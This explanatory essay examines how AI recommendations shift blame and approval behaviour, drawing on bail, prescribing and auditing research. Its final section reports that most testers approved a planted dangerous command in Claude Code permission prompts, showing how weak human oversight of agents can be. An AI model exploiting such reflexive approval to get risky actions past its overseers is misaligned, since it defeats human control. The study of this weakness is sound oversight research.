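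A person who approves an agent's steps one at a time may also not see how they fit together. For example, if the employee has already approved a fraudster's request to change the supplier's phone number, a call to check the bank details will reach the fraudster. The gauges in Skitka's simulator were always right, so checking them could not mislead the students.

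## How following an AI's recommendation affects blame

If a fraudster wrote the supplier's email, the employee who approved the payment can tell the auditor that the agent recommended it. Employees have cover if they expect less blame for a wrong decision because they followed a recommendation. A recommendation can therefore change a decision by informing the employee, for example by pointing out that the invoice matches a purchase order. It can also change a decision by reducing the blame the employee expects if following it proves wrong, even if it tells them nothing new.

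Protection from blame only matters to people who expect to answer for their decisions. Telling an employee about an audit gives them a reason to check the AI agent's proposals, but also a reason to follow them, so they can share the blame if a payment goes wrong.

The two effects are hard to tell apart because most recommendations come with new information. Employees who approve more payments after their company installs an agent may trust its reading of the invoices, or they may feel safer because they can cite its recommendation if they are blamed. To separate them, a researcher needs to study people who already had the information and then received only a recommendation. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found such a case in Kentucky's criminal courts.

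### Kentucky's bail judges

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant must put up money, called bail, to leave jail before trial. Albright calls the decision lenient if the judge asks for no money, and harsh if the judge asks for money or keeps the defendant in jail. The legal aim is to set the lowest bail that will bring the defendant back to court and keep the public safe.

Kentucky's judges usually decided within a few minutes, over the phone, after a court official described the case. The official could also tell them the defendant's risk level, a prediction of whether the defendant would miss a court date or face a new arrest. The level came from a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions. Having another case pending added seven points, for example, and an earlier felony conviction added one. Totals of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate risk, and 14 to 24 high risk. Judges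 heard the level but not the points.

The legislature wanted judges to release more people. In June 2011, a new state law recommended lenient bail for all low-risk and moderate-risk defendants and made no recommendation for high-risk ones. It did not change how officials calculated risk, so judges received no new information about any defendant. About 90 per cent of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been lenient in only 32 per cent of cases. The law's recommendation applied to risk scores below 14. Albright calculates that a recommendation matching existing practice would have applied only to scores below 4.

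Albright compares two theories of why such a recommendation might matter, using a model of a judge who worries only about damage to their reputation. A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime has visibly made a mistake. A judge who keeps someone in jail can't be proved wrong in the same way, because nobody will ever know what that person would have done, though the model still attaches some cost to jailing people. The judge is lenient when

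chance of misconduct × blame for misconduct < chance of detention × cost of detention

Suppose a judge thinks a defendant has a 20 per cent chance of misconduct if released, and expects 40 units of blame if it happens. Lenient bail then has an expected loss of 8 units. Suppose also that harsh bail, which requires money, would keep the defendant in jail half the time, and that the judge counts jailing the defendant as a loss of 10 units. Harsh bail then has an expected loss of 5 units, so the judge chooses it. If following a recommendation for lenient bail halves the blame, the expected loss from lenient bail falls to 4 units, and the judge switches to it while still believing the chance of misconduct is 20 per cent.

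If recommendations only give judges information, the new law should not have changed bail decisions, since judges could already hear the risk level. If recommendations reduce the blame judges face, judges should have set lenient bail more often for low- and moderate-risk defendants and as often as before for high-risk ones.

### What happened after the law changed

Albright analysed about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, excluding offences for which the same law required the police to issue a citation instead of making an arrest, because that change could have altered which defendants came before the judges. The rate of lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 15 percentage points from 31 per cent. It did not rise similarly for high-risk defendants.

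The Intercept (2020) reported a comparable rise of 13 points in the months after Kentucky made risk assessments mandatory. It also argued that judges who appear to ignore the recommendations had undercut such tools' limited success.

Albright then looked at cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk. A defendant with 13 points is much like one with 14, but judges received a recommendation only for the one with 13. The table shows how much more often judges were lenient just below each boundary than just above it.

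| Boundary | Before the law | After the law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate and high risk | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low and moderate risk | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

The recommendation explains only part of the gap of 12.7 percentage points. Defendants just below the boundary were also labelled "moderate" instead of "high", and fewer of them had felony convictions. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points, so Albright subtracts that earlier gap, which leaves 6.2. Judges were lenient to only 16 per cent of defendants with a score of 14, so this is an increase of about 40 per cent.

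However, the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had previously been optional. Some of the increase could therefore reflect the new information given to judges who were hearing the risk level for the first time. To estimate how many there were, Albright compared defendants just either side of the boundary between low and moderate risk, who received the same recommendation. The label made a difference of 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges had already used risk levels in about 80 per cent of cases. Adjusting for the remaining cases puts the effect of the recommendation at 4.6 to 6.2 points, or 30 to 40 per cent. An earlier draft, Albright (2024), put it at 50 per cent, and McKay (2025) repeats that figure in *Who decides?*, an account for general readers.

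The lower end of this range depends heavily on the 80 per cent figure. By the same arithmetic, if judges had used risk levels in only half of cases, the recommendation's effect could have been as low as zero. *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, an article on Kentucky's courts, says that many judges chose not to use the tool before the law, but it gives no number. The marginal cases alone therefore leave some doubt about the recommendation's effect.

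Albright's other test avoids most of this problem. It uses the roughly 7 per cent of cases that involved a misdemeanour and a defendant with a score of zero. These defendants had no convictions, no missed court dates and no other case pending, so a judge had little need for a checklist to see that they were low risk. Lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from a base of 66 per cent. It is hard to attribute this rise to new information, because judges would have learned almost nothing from the label "low risk".

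### Why this is only indirect evidence of cover

These results count against the theory that recommendations only give judges information, but they don't show that judges were avoiding blame. Albright assumed in the model that judges' costs come from criticism, and the court records don't measure criticism or how much judges feared it. A summary of Albright's research for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis is more cautious than the paper, referring only to "changing the cost of certain decisions".

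Judges may instead have thought that an elected legislature was entitled to decide how much risk the public should bear. They would then have followed the recommendation even if nobody could criticise them. They may also have wanted to avoid the work of overriding it, since they had to give a reason for doing so. Albright notes that a few words to the official on the phone, such as "flight risk", were enough, but having to give even a brief reason makes the recommended option the default.

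Other evidence makes blame a more plausible explanation. In New York City, where politicians had recently tried to reform bail, judges routinely announced in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. Albright, who describes this, told McKay that some of the blame for a lenient choice in Kentucky may likewise go to the legislature. Albright and Esthappan (2024, *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*) both report other researchers' finding that judges became harsher after the police arrested an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime. Such an arrest reveals little about the next defendant, but it could remind judges how much criticism a release can attract.

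Studies of other recommendations show large effects but don't establish the cause. Albright describes research on sentencing guidelines in which officials' arithmetical errors sometimes made the recommended sentence too high or too low, and these errors affected the sentences judges gave. The judges may have followed the recommendations to protect themselves from blame, or they may not have noticed the mistakes. Release rates in American immigration detention halved after the authorities removed recommendations to release people, but they changed the predictions at the same time.

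Kentucky's judges may also have become less interested in the recommendations. According to Esthappan, a 2018 evaluation by Megan Stevenson found that their use of risk assessments rose sharply and then fell just as sharply, as officials' initial support for the tool waned. This would make sense if judges had followed the recommendations partly for protection from blame, since a recommendation offers little protection once officials stop defending it. But judges might equally have returned to old habits once nobody was encouraging them to change.

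### Judges who cite the score when it helps

Esthappan interviewed 27 judges at four large American criminal courts in 2022 and 2023 about how they use risk scores, and also spent 50 hours observing hearings at one of the courts. The judges varied in how much they trusted the scores, but many used them to justify decisions they expected to be unpopular.

The judges had reason to worry about criticism. Some had to stand for re-election. In one county, judges spoke of a rule named after the local newspaper, and one explained that it meant not wanting to appear in tomorrow's edition because of today's decision. Another said that whenever a released defendant hurt someone, every judge who saw the news thought it could have been their own case.

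In most of the hearings Esthappan observed, the judge began by announcing that a statistically validated risk assessment guided the day's decisions. Judges cited the score when it supported what they wanted to do. Otherwise, they said they were ruling "despite" the score and gave a brief moral assessment of the case. In one hearing, the defence lawyer was citing a low score to argue for release when the judge interrupted and ordered detention, because the defendant had carried a gun with an extended magazine.

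A judge whom Esthappan calls Judge Hall was the most direct about using the score to deflect blame. He said that judges sometimes use it to justify a decision the victim opposes, such as releasing someone the victim wants in jail. The judge can then attribute the result to the assessment and the law.

Cover from blame makes a recommendation easier to follow, so whether it improves a decision depends on whether the recommendation is sound. Judge Hall may have thought release was right but needed help to defend it. A junior employee in the accounts department who suspects fraud might not dare to hold up a payment the department head wants. If the agent flags the change of bank details as suspicious, the employee can refuse the payment and point to the warning.

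The interviews also suggest that people don't necessarily follow a recommendation just because doing so would protect them from blame. If the judges mostly cited scores that agreed with them, the scores may have changed their explanations more than their decisions. An employee could similarly decide on a first impression each time, writing "approved as the agent recommended" on one payment and "refused despite the agent's recommendation" on the next.

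Judges were also describing their own behaviour, and those who agreed to talk may differ from the 34 others who handled such hearings at the four courts. Interviews can't establish what a judge would have decided without the score, so they can't show how often the scores changed a decision. Albright's comparison of cases can show that decisions changed but not why, and Esthappan's interviews add the judges' own reasons for citing the scores. Together, the two studies make it more believable that judges use the scores as cover against blame than either does alone.

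### Whether overriding would have been better

Protection from blame for following a recommendation is harmful when it stops someone from rejecting a bad one. If people mostly reject good recommendations, discouraging rejections could improve the results. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail decisions, where judges often override an algorithm that recommends release or detention. They found that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of those judges did no better than random.

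Nobody can observe whether a person in jail would have missed a court date or committed a crime if released, so Angelova and colleagues had to develop new statistical methods to compare the judges with the algorithm.

For these judges, a little protection from blame for following the algorithm would probably have done more good than harm. The same may not be true of an approver. The judges had only a few minutes and could do little more than weigh the facts of the case differently from the algorithm, but the employee in the accounts department can call the supplier and learn something the agent doesn't know. A refusal after that call is very different from a refusal based on a feeling about the email, but both would count as overrides.

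A count of bad overrides also doesn't measure how much harm each mistake does. One refusal that stopped a £48,000 fraud would outweigh nine wrong refusals that each led to a £50 late fee.

### How cover could affect an approver

The logic of Albright's model also applies to payments, although there the employee can be caught out by either mistake.

Suppose an employee would expect 100 units of blame for sending money to a fraudster and 2 for holding up a genuine payment. To minimise their expected blame, they should approve a payment if they think the chance of fraud is below about 2 per cent. Now suppose an AI agent recommends the payment. Following the recommendation reduces the blame for a wrong approval to 40 units, while going against it raises the blame for a wrong refusal to 3. The employee should then approve if they think the chance of fraud is below about 7 per cent. They are no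 better at recognising fraud, and will approve more fraudulent payments as well as more genuine ones.

The cover that a recommendation provides can also make checking less worthwhile. Suppose the employee thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of fraud, and that phoning the supplier would settle the matter but take effort equivalent to 0.6 units of blame. Without a recommendation, the expected blame for approving unchecked is 1 unit, so the call is worth making. A recommendation reduces the expected blame to 0.4 units, which is less than the effort of calling. The employee would therefore approve the payment unchecked because of the recommendation, even if the agent's reasons had not changed their estimate of the risk.

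These figures are invented, and real employees don't calculate blame in units. But a company could test whether cover from blame affects its staff by copying what happened in Kentucky. It could show every employee the same evidence and risk rating for each payment, and add the words "Recommended: approve" for a randomly chosen half of the employees. If that half approved more payments, the words would have had an effect beyond the information. To test whether blame was the reason, the company could tell some of them beforehand that the auditor will ignore the agent's recommendation when judging their decisions. If the effect disappeared for them, cover would be the likely explanation.

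### Expected blame and actual blame

Employees decide based on the blame they expect, even if they misjudge how others will react. They may approve a payment because they think the AI agent's recommendation will protect them, then find that the auditor considers trusting the agent to be the mistake. Or they may refuse a sound proposal for fear of criticism that would never have come.

The bail research is mostly about the blame judges expect. Esthappan concludes that judges take a political risk when they release someone against the score's advice, but face no political consequences when they are harsher than the score suggests. The evidence comes from judges, not from the voters and journalists whose criticism they fear. A judge who has never been criticized after following a score can't tell whether the score prevented criticism.

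In Albright's one example of actual blame, a district attorney in Milwaukee faced calls for removal over the low bail set for a man who later committed a lethal crime, and part of the criticism was that the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment. This suggests that people can attract extra blame for departing from a recommendation, but it doesn't show that they attract less for following one. The public might have been just as angry if the assessment had supported low bail. Albright also quotes a school therapist who was uneasy about releasing a patient whom an algorithm had rated high-risk, but the therapist was again describing expected blame.

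An experiment can measure actual blame more directly. The researcher describes the same lost payment to several groups of auditors, varying only whether the agent recommended it and whether the employee followed the recommendation. If the auditors blame the employee less for following the agent than for approving the payment without a recommendation, the recommendation does protect the employee from some blame. The researcher can also ask employees to predict the auditors' ratings. If they predict a larger reduction in blame than the auditors give, they overestimate that protection.

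Following a recommendation may give an approver less protection from blame than it gives a judge. Kentucky's recommendation came from a legislature, which had the authority to set policy and could answer for it in public. An AI agent cannot answer to anyone, so the blame would have to pass to whoever chose or configured it. If that person is the approver's manager, they may not want to accept the blame. A company that employs approvers to catch an agent's mistakes also has little reason to accept one of those mistakes as an excuse.

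A company can prevent misunderstandings by stating in advance what will protect an employee from blame. If it says only that following the agent is no excuse, employees may simply refuse more payments. It could instead promise not to blame an employee who rang the supplier before approving a payment that still went wrong, while holding responsible one who approved it because the agent recommended it. The company would have to keep this promise even after an expensive loss, because other employees will give more weight to how it treats the colleague involved than to its written policy.

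### When a machine can overrule the person

In the cases so far, the recommendation came first and the person could point to it afterwards. Almog and colleagues (2024) studied the reverse order in *AI oversight and human mistakes*, where tennis umpires decide first and a machine can then publicly correct them. Albright cites the paper as evidence that mistakes have worse consequences for the people who make them when an AI system can overrule them in public.

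An umpire can call a ball out when it landed in, or in when it landed out. An umpire who wants to avoid a public correction can watch the ball more closely, which should reduce both mistakes, or favour whichever call is less embarrassing to get wrong, which makes one mistake rarer and the other more common. A researcher has to count the two mistakes separately to tell which has happened, as with approvals and refusals.

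A company would create a similar situation if it ran a second fraud check on every decision and showed the whole department which ones it reversed. Employees would have no recommendation to point to, and their colleagues would see their mistakes. But if the check examined only approved payments, an employee could avoid reversals by refusing any doubtful payment.

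## Having to sign and to write down a reason

A company could make approvers answerable by requiring them to enter a reason on the approval screen and storing it with their name where colleagues can read it. American clinics have tested similar requirements on doctors and nurses, in trials with real patients that lasted up to 18 months. The results are the best available evidence on how having to give a reason affects people at work.

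### A reason for every antibiotic

Viruses cause most coughs and colds, and antibiotics don't work on viruses. Doctors often prescribe them anyway, partly because they think patients expect it. Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, tested three ways of discouraging this among 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles:

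- Written reason: when a clinician ordered an antibiotic for a cold, bronchitis or flu, an alert summarised the guideline and asked why the patient needed it.
- Peer comparison: clinicians received regular emails comparing their prescribing with that of the best tenth of their colleagues. Anyone outside that tenth read "You are not a top performer."
- Suggested alternatives: the software listed other treatments the clinician could offer.

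The study protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment* (Persell, Friedberg and colleagues, 2013), describes how the written reason worked. Clinicians could always prescribe the antibiotic, but the alert warned them that other clinicians would see their reason in the patient's record. If they left the reason blank, the record would read "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". If they cancelled the antibiotic, they didn't have to give a reason and nothing appeared in the record.

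The researchers assigned each of the three methods to practices at random, so some practices had two or three and others had none. All the clinicians first took a short course on the guidelines. The table shows how often they prescribed antibiotics at visits where the guidelines advised against them.

| Method | At the start | After 18 months | Extra fall compared with course only |
|---|---|---|---|
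| Course only | 24.1% | 13.1% | |
| Written reason | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 points |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 points |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 points (not significant) |

Having to write a reason clearly reduced unnecessary prescribing. But prescribing also fell by 11 percentage points among clinicians who only took the course, so a company that started requiring approvers to write a reason and compared approvals before and after would probably overestimate the requirement's effect.

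An earlier pilot shows how misleading such a comparison could be. Persell, Doctor and colleagues (2016), in *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, tried the same three methods on 28 clinicians at one practice in Chicago. Prescribing at visits that didn't call for antibiotics fell from 24.7 to 5.2 per cent overall, and it fell whether or not clinicians had to give reasons. In the trial year, those who had to give reasons prescribed at 4.7 per cent of these visits and the rest at 5.9 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers suspect that the clinicians changed because they knew someone was studying them, or because colleagues in the same clinic talked to each other. With only 46 unnecessary prescriptions that year, the pilot was too small to rule out a useful effect from giving reasons.

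### When the prompts stopped

After the larger trial, the researchers stopped all the interventions and tracked prescribing for another year (Linder, Meeker and colleagues, 2017, *Effects of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care*). CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* gives the rates, which start slightly above the trial's own closing figures. Unnecessary prescribing rose from 6.1 to 10.2 per cent among clinicians who had been writing reasons, while it kept falling, from 14.2 to 11.8 per cent, among those who had only taken the course. The gap between the two groups shrank from 8.1 points to 1.6 and was no longer statistically significant.

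The effect of peer comparison lasted better. After the emails stopped, prescribing rose only from 4.8 to 6.3 per cent and stayed significantly below that of the course-only group. Linder and colleagues suggest that clinicians quickly notice when an alert stops appearing but may not notice when emails stop. The emails may also have led them to see careful prescribing as part of being a good doctor.

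The effect of peer comparison doesn't always last, though. In a separate programme at 29 practices, described in *Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses*, clinicians had a teaching session and then feedback comparing them with their peers. They prescribed antibiotics at 35.2 per cent of visits for respiratory illness before the programme and 23.0 per cent during it. In the 14 months after the feedback stopped, the rate was 28.9 per cent, so about half of the improvement had been lost.

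A company should therefore expect to keep a reason box for as long as it wants the effect. It could also send emails like those in the antibiotic study, but it would need a sensible measure for comparing employees. The antibiotic researchers could use the diagnosis in the record to count bad prescriptions. An accounts department usually can't tell which approvals were bad, but it could compare the share of bank-detail changes for which each employee rang the supplier.

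### Following a rule or thinking harder

Persell and colleagues, who designed the prompt, expected it to work in three ways. The alert would remind clinicians what their profession expects. The record would expose them to their colleagues' judgement. Not prescribing would become the default, because prescribing would take extra effort.

None of these requires a clinician to think harder about the patient. The clinicians had all taken the course and could assume that colleagues would read their reasons with the guideline in mind. In Tetlock's terms, they knew their audience's views, and people who know their audience's views tend to adopt them. Here those views were medically sound, so conforming to them improved the clinicians' decisions.

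The trial could not easily have detected better judgement. Its main measure covered only visits at which antibiotics are almost never right, so a clinician who became less willing to prescribe for everyone would score as well as one who became better at recognising the few patients who need an antibiotic. The pilot also recorded prescribing for sinusitis and sore throats, where antibiotics are sometimes right, and requiring a reason had no detectable effect there.

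The return to old habits also fits this explanation. If writing reasons had changed how clinicians thought about coughs, some of the change should have lasted after the alerts stopped. This evidence is not conclusive, because an alert that made clinicians think afresh about each patient would also stop working once it stopped appearing. But in the laboratory experiments, having to justify their judgements did not make people more accurate, so there is little reason to prefer that account.

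If employees in the accounts department had to fill in a box explaining why they hadn't rung the supplier, more of them would probably ring. The box would help much less with an unusual proposal that no rule covers, where the employee has to work out what could go wrong.

### Opioids and unnecessary tests

Two later trials tested written reasons on other decisions, with different results. In *Effect of Different Interventions to Help Primary Care Clinicians*, Kraemer, Althouse and colleagues (2022) studied opioid prescribing at 48 practices for 22,616 patients with new back pain, joint pain or headaches. None of the patients had received an opioid in the past year. Clinicians at every practice saw an alert with a guideline when they ordered an opioid. Some also had to write a reason, some received monthly emails comparing them with colleagues, and some had both.

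| Method | Patients prescribed an opioid |
|---|---|
| Guideline only | 4.2% |
| Guideline and written reason | 3.6% |
| Guideline and peer comparison | 2.6% |
| All three | 1.9% |

After adjusting for differences between practices, Kraemer and colleagues found that peer comparison reduced the odds of an opioid prescription by 40 per cent. The estimated reduction from having to give a reason was 26 per cent, but the uncertainty ranged from a 54 per cent reduction to an 18 per cent increase. The trial therefore doesn't show whether having to give a reason helped. The researchers had planned for opioid prescriptions at about 20 per cent of visits, but prescribing was so rare that even a substantial effect was hard to detect.

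The result for peer comparison is also odd, because prescribing in that group was already lower before the first email went out. The clinicians may have been expecting the emails, or the practices may have differed from the start. The researchers couldn't check because they had no reliable records from before the trial.

The box was also weaker than the one in the antibiotic trial, because the committees that controlled the clinics' software asked the researchers to leave out the sentence recording that a clinician had given no reason. Clinicians could therefore skip the box without leaving a visible sign. The omission may matter a good deal, since the sentence makes it embarrassing to give no reason, but no trial has compared boxes with and without the sentence.

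Across all four groups, clinicians went ahead with 88 per cent of their opioid orders after seeing the alert. Kraemer and colleagues suspect the clinicians had already decided. An accounts employee who sees the box only after pressing "approve" may just defend that choice, as participants who had already committed themselves did in the 1989 experiment. The box should appear with the email, before either button works.

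The other trial was about tests and treatments that often do older patients more harm than good. *Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability* (Persell, Petito and colleagues, 2024) followed 371 clinicians at 60 practices for 18 months. All were offered a short online course. Half also saw alerts describing the possible harms and what their colleagues or the guidelines considered normal. The alerts for two kinds of test asked for a reason for testing, which then appeared in the patient's record under the heading "Testing Justification", but the alert for overtreatment of diabetes didn't ask for a reason.

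The alerts reduced blood tests for prostate cancer in men of 76 and over by 8.7 per 100 patients a year, compared with the course alone. They reduced urine tests without a specific recorded reason in women of 65 and over by 5.5 per 100. Overtreatment of diabetes fell by only 1.4 per 100. Changing a patient's diabetes medicine is a bigger step than not ordering a test, so the difference may not be due to the written reason. The clinicians who wrote reasons saw the warnings about harm at the same moment, so the trial can't separate the effects of the two.

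Persell and colleagues compare their trial with one by Ho and colleagues, which found no significant reduction with similar alerts that only stated the recommendations. This suggests that the warnings, the comparison with colleagues or the written reason helped. However, a simple recommendation did reduce prostate tests in a non-randomised study at a group of veterans' clinics in Los Angeles.

The reduction in prostate testing came mostly from the comparison group, whose adjusted testing rate rose by 8.2 per 100 while the rate among clinicians with alerts hardly changed. The alerts seem to have prevented an increase, which may have come from patients returning after the pandemic.

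The fall in unnecessary urine tests may partly reflect better record-keeping. A test counted as unnecessary if the record contained no diagnosis that explained it, so clinicians could improve their figures by recording a diagnosis and ordering the test as before. Total urinalyses, whatever the reason for them, fell by only about 1 per 100 women. HealthDay's *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* (2025) reports that after the alerts ended, the effect on prostate tests disappeared but the effect on urine tests lasted. That could be because clinicians had formed a habit of recording the diagnosis, or of ordering fewer tests.

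Accounts employees could learn the same trick. If the software lets them skip giving a reason by ticking "supplier contacted", they may tick it more often without making more calls. A company can check by comparing the ticks with its phone records.

This trial also tested for harm from doing too little, the medical equivalent of a wrong refusal. Women whose clinicians saw the alerts were no more likely to need emergency care for urinary infections. Among diabetes patients whose blood sugar had been tightly controlled, about 0.5 more per 100 developed poorly controlled blood sugar if their clinicians saw the alerts. Eighteen months was too short to find out whether skipping prostate tests did any harm.

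### What clinicians actually wrote

Clinicians who were asked for reasons didn't write much. *A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions* (2022) examined 560 reasons from pilot studies on opioids, risky combinations of medicines, and unnecessary tests. Clinicians gave a reason in 64 per cent of cases and otherwise left the record to show that they had given none. The reasons averaged 29 characters, about the length of one that read "acute pain, short course".

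Some clinicians only named a complaint, such as "anxiety". Some wrote that the "benefits outweigh risk", which could justify almost any prescription. Others wrote "discussed". A few gave much more informative reasons. For example, one who ordered a prostate test wrote that the man had bone pain and had refused to have an earlier high result investigated.

Three doctors then rated whether each reason justified the decision. They rated 65 per cent "uncertain", and had to discuss 70 per cent before agreeing on a rating. The raters saw only the text in the box, so their ratings don't show that most of the decisions were bad. Where the reason given was "anxiety", for example, the rest of the patient's record might have justified the prescription.

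The reasons also come only from clinicians who went ahead with the order. Any clinician who cancelled because they had no good reason left nothing for the raters to read. A reason box can therefore stop bad orders even if most of the reasons it collects are poor. Similarly, an auditor who finds "looks fine" beside hundreds of payments learns little about how many bad payments the box prevented.

But the auditor has also learned little about whether the employee checked the payments that went through. Someone in the accounts department could write "genuine invoice" after ringing the supplier or after only glancing at the screen. Asking "Whom did you speak to, and on what number?" would help, because it takes no longer to answer and the auditor can verify the answer.

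The reasons can also reveal faults in the system that asks for them. Some clinicians gave a diagnosis that should have prevented the alert if it had been in the right part of the record. The researchers recommend reading the early responses to find such faults. If employees keep writing that a supplier has merged with another company, the accounts department may need a separate procedure for mergers.

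### Who has to give a reason

In the antibiotic trial, clinicians had to explain prescribing but not declining to prescribe. The designers chose this because nearly every prescription the alert was meant to stop was a mistake. A company using an AI agent can require employees to explain only approvals or only refusals, and whichever decision needs no explanation becomes the easy choice. The bail judges in Kentucky had to give a reason only when they departed from the recommendation, which made following it the easy choice.

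Suppose again that an employee expects 100 units of blame for paying a fraudster and 2 for holding up a genuine payment, and that writing a reason takes effort equivalent to half a unit of blame. The table shows the chance of fraud at which the employee would switch from approving to refusing.

| Reason required for | Refuses if the chance of fraud exceeds |
|---|---|
| Neither decision | 2.0% |
| Refusing only | 2.5% |
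| Approving only | 1.5% |
| Both decisions | 2.0% |

Requiring a reason for one decision only makes the other more common, unless writing the reason also leads the employee to check.

Whether that is an improvement depends on how many proposals are harmful. If a demand for reasons led clinicians to cancel one in ten unnecessary prescriptions, every cancellation would be a gain. But a similar demand might lead an accounts employee to refuse one in ten proposed payments regardless of merit. If 20 of 1,000 proposals were harmful, the employee would stop 2 harmful payments and hold up 98 sound ones. The success of the antibiotic prompt is therefore a poor argument for asking approvers to justify every approval.

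Companies may end up with the opposite arrangement without noticing, requiring a reason only when someone rejects a proposal. Many would find this natural, since the reason could help to improve the agent. But it makes careful employees do extra work every time they act on a doubt.

Asking for a reason for both approvals and rejections removes the bias but adds a lot of writing. At 30 seconds each, 1,000 reasons take more than eight hours, and tired employees will soon settle on a stock phrase. The company could require reasons only for the riskiest proposals. If 20 of the 1,000 involve new bank details, writing reasons for those would take ten minutes.

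It could also demand a reason only when the employee hasn't followed the rule. An employee who has rung the supplier would press either button and write nothing further, while one who hasn't would have to explain why not. This is closer to what made the antibiotic prompt work, because employees would have to justify departing from sound practice, whether or not they agree with the agent.

### When the agent has already written the reason

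In the antibiotic trial, clinicians had an empty box for their reasons and no ready-made ones to choose from. But an AI agent will usually have already put reasons on the approver's screen, and the approver can copy them into the box.

Copying the agent's explanation into the box removes most of what could have made the box useful. The employee no longer has to stop and find words, which is when they might have noticed a gap. They also have less to fear from colleagues who read the record, because the agent's explanation is longer and better written than what most people would type in a hurry. The auditor can't use the text to judge the employee, because it would be the same whether or not the employee had opened the email.

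Pasting the agent's reasons also brings back the bias towards approving that a symmetrical rule was supposed to remove. The agent writes reasons only for the action it proposes, so the approver can paste a reason for approving but must write one for refusing. In the example with units of blame, a company that requires a reason for both decisions would expect the employee to refuse when the chance of fraud is above 2.0 per cent. If the employee can paste the reason for approving, the threshold rises to 2.5 per cent, the same as if the company required reasons only for refusals.

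The company could have the agent draft a case for refusing as well. That would make refusing as easy as approving and might draw attention to a risk the employee had missed. But the employee could then copy whichever text suited a decision they had already made, and the record would look thoughtful whether they approved or refused.

Banning copying is unlikely to achieve much, because employees can retype or reword the agent's text, or ask another AI system to do it. A better defence is to ask for information the agent doesn't have unless the employee provides it, such as who answered the phone at the supplier and what they said. "Spoke to Maria in their accounts team on the number from the 2019 contract, and she confirmed the change" is a strong reason to pay, even if it is poorly written. An employee could invent it, but telling a lie that a phone record could expose is a much bigger step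 than pasting a paragraph.

Some copying is harmless. If the employee has made the call, copying the agent's summary of the invoice saves time and gives the auditor useful background. The company only needs to store the agent's reasons separately and automatically, and reserve the box for what the employee did.

The clinical trials didn't test ready-made reasons, so we don't know how much copying them would weaken the effect. A company could find out by giving one group of employees an empty box, another a box already filled with the agent's reasons, and a third a question about what they checked themselves, then comparing how often each group wrongly approved or refused an action.

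### A name without a reason

If employees paste their reasons, their names may be the only part of the record that is their own. Auditing offers some evidence on the effect of a name alone, because both Britain and the United States have made audit firms identify the partner responsible for each audit.

In Britain, for financial years starting from April 2008, the partner leading an audit must sign the report in their own name on behalf of the firm. *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) found that audits appeared to improve after the change. Companies' accounts showed fewer signs of managed earnings, and auditors more often issued qualified opinions, which state reservations about the accounts. Audit fees also rose.

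Since 2017, American audit firms have had to name the partner in charge of an audit in a form filed with the audit regulator, but the partner doesn't have to sign the report personally. Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, compared changes in the affected audits with changes in comparison groups and found no clear evidence that the rule had improved audits.

Signing a report may feel more personal than being named in a form, which would explain the difference. But the British rule came in during the financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be careful, and comparing the years before and after can't easily separate the rule's effect from the crisis's. An increase in qualified opinions is also ambiguous, like an increase in refusals, since auditors may have found more problems or just become more cautious. The American result covers only the first years of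 the rule.

Partners in both countries were already known to their firms and clients before the rules changed, so the new requirements mainly identified them to outsiders. Most approvers are also already identifiable, because the payment software records who pressed the button, so their manager would learn nothing new from a typed signature. A signature could matter more in a department where everyone approves payments through a shared "accounts team" login. An employee there who pastes in the agent's reasons can expect that nobody will ever trace the payment to them. A personal login would change that, even without a signature or a written reason.

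## When an answerable approver inspects, approves unread or refuses

An employee whose name is on every approval can still approve a proposal without reading it. They can also inspect it first or refuse it unread, and having to answer for the decision changes how attractive each option is. The most detailed recent figures on what approvers do are for software developers who supervise AI agents and judges who decide on search warrants.

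### Approving an agent's commands

Anthropic, an AI company, sells Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. By default, Claude Code used to ask permission before every file change and every command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. For individual and team subscribers, Anthropic replaced most of these requests with an automated check in August 2026.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of the requests. Anthropic's later report, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97 per cent and says developers face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day. Reading 200 requests at 30 seconds each would take an hour and 40 minutes.

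Anthropic thinks the high rate means that many users click "approve" by reflex. The rate alone can't show this, because most of the commands were probably harmless. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent showed them before starting work. They may have read the plans more carefully, but they may also have rejected safe plans that weren't what they wanted.

A planted test gives better evidence. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Testers may have grown tired of reading, but the drop may also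 reflect that those who click fastest are the most likely to reach 50 requests.

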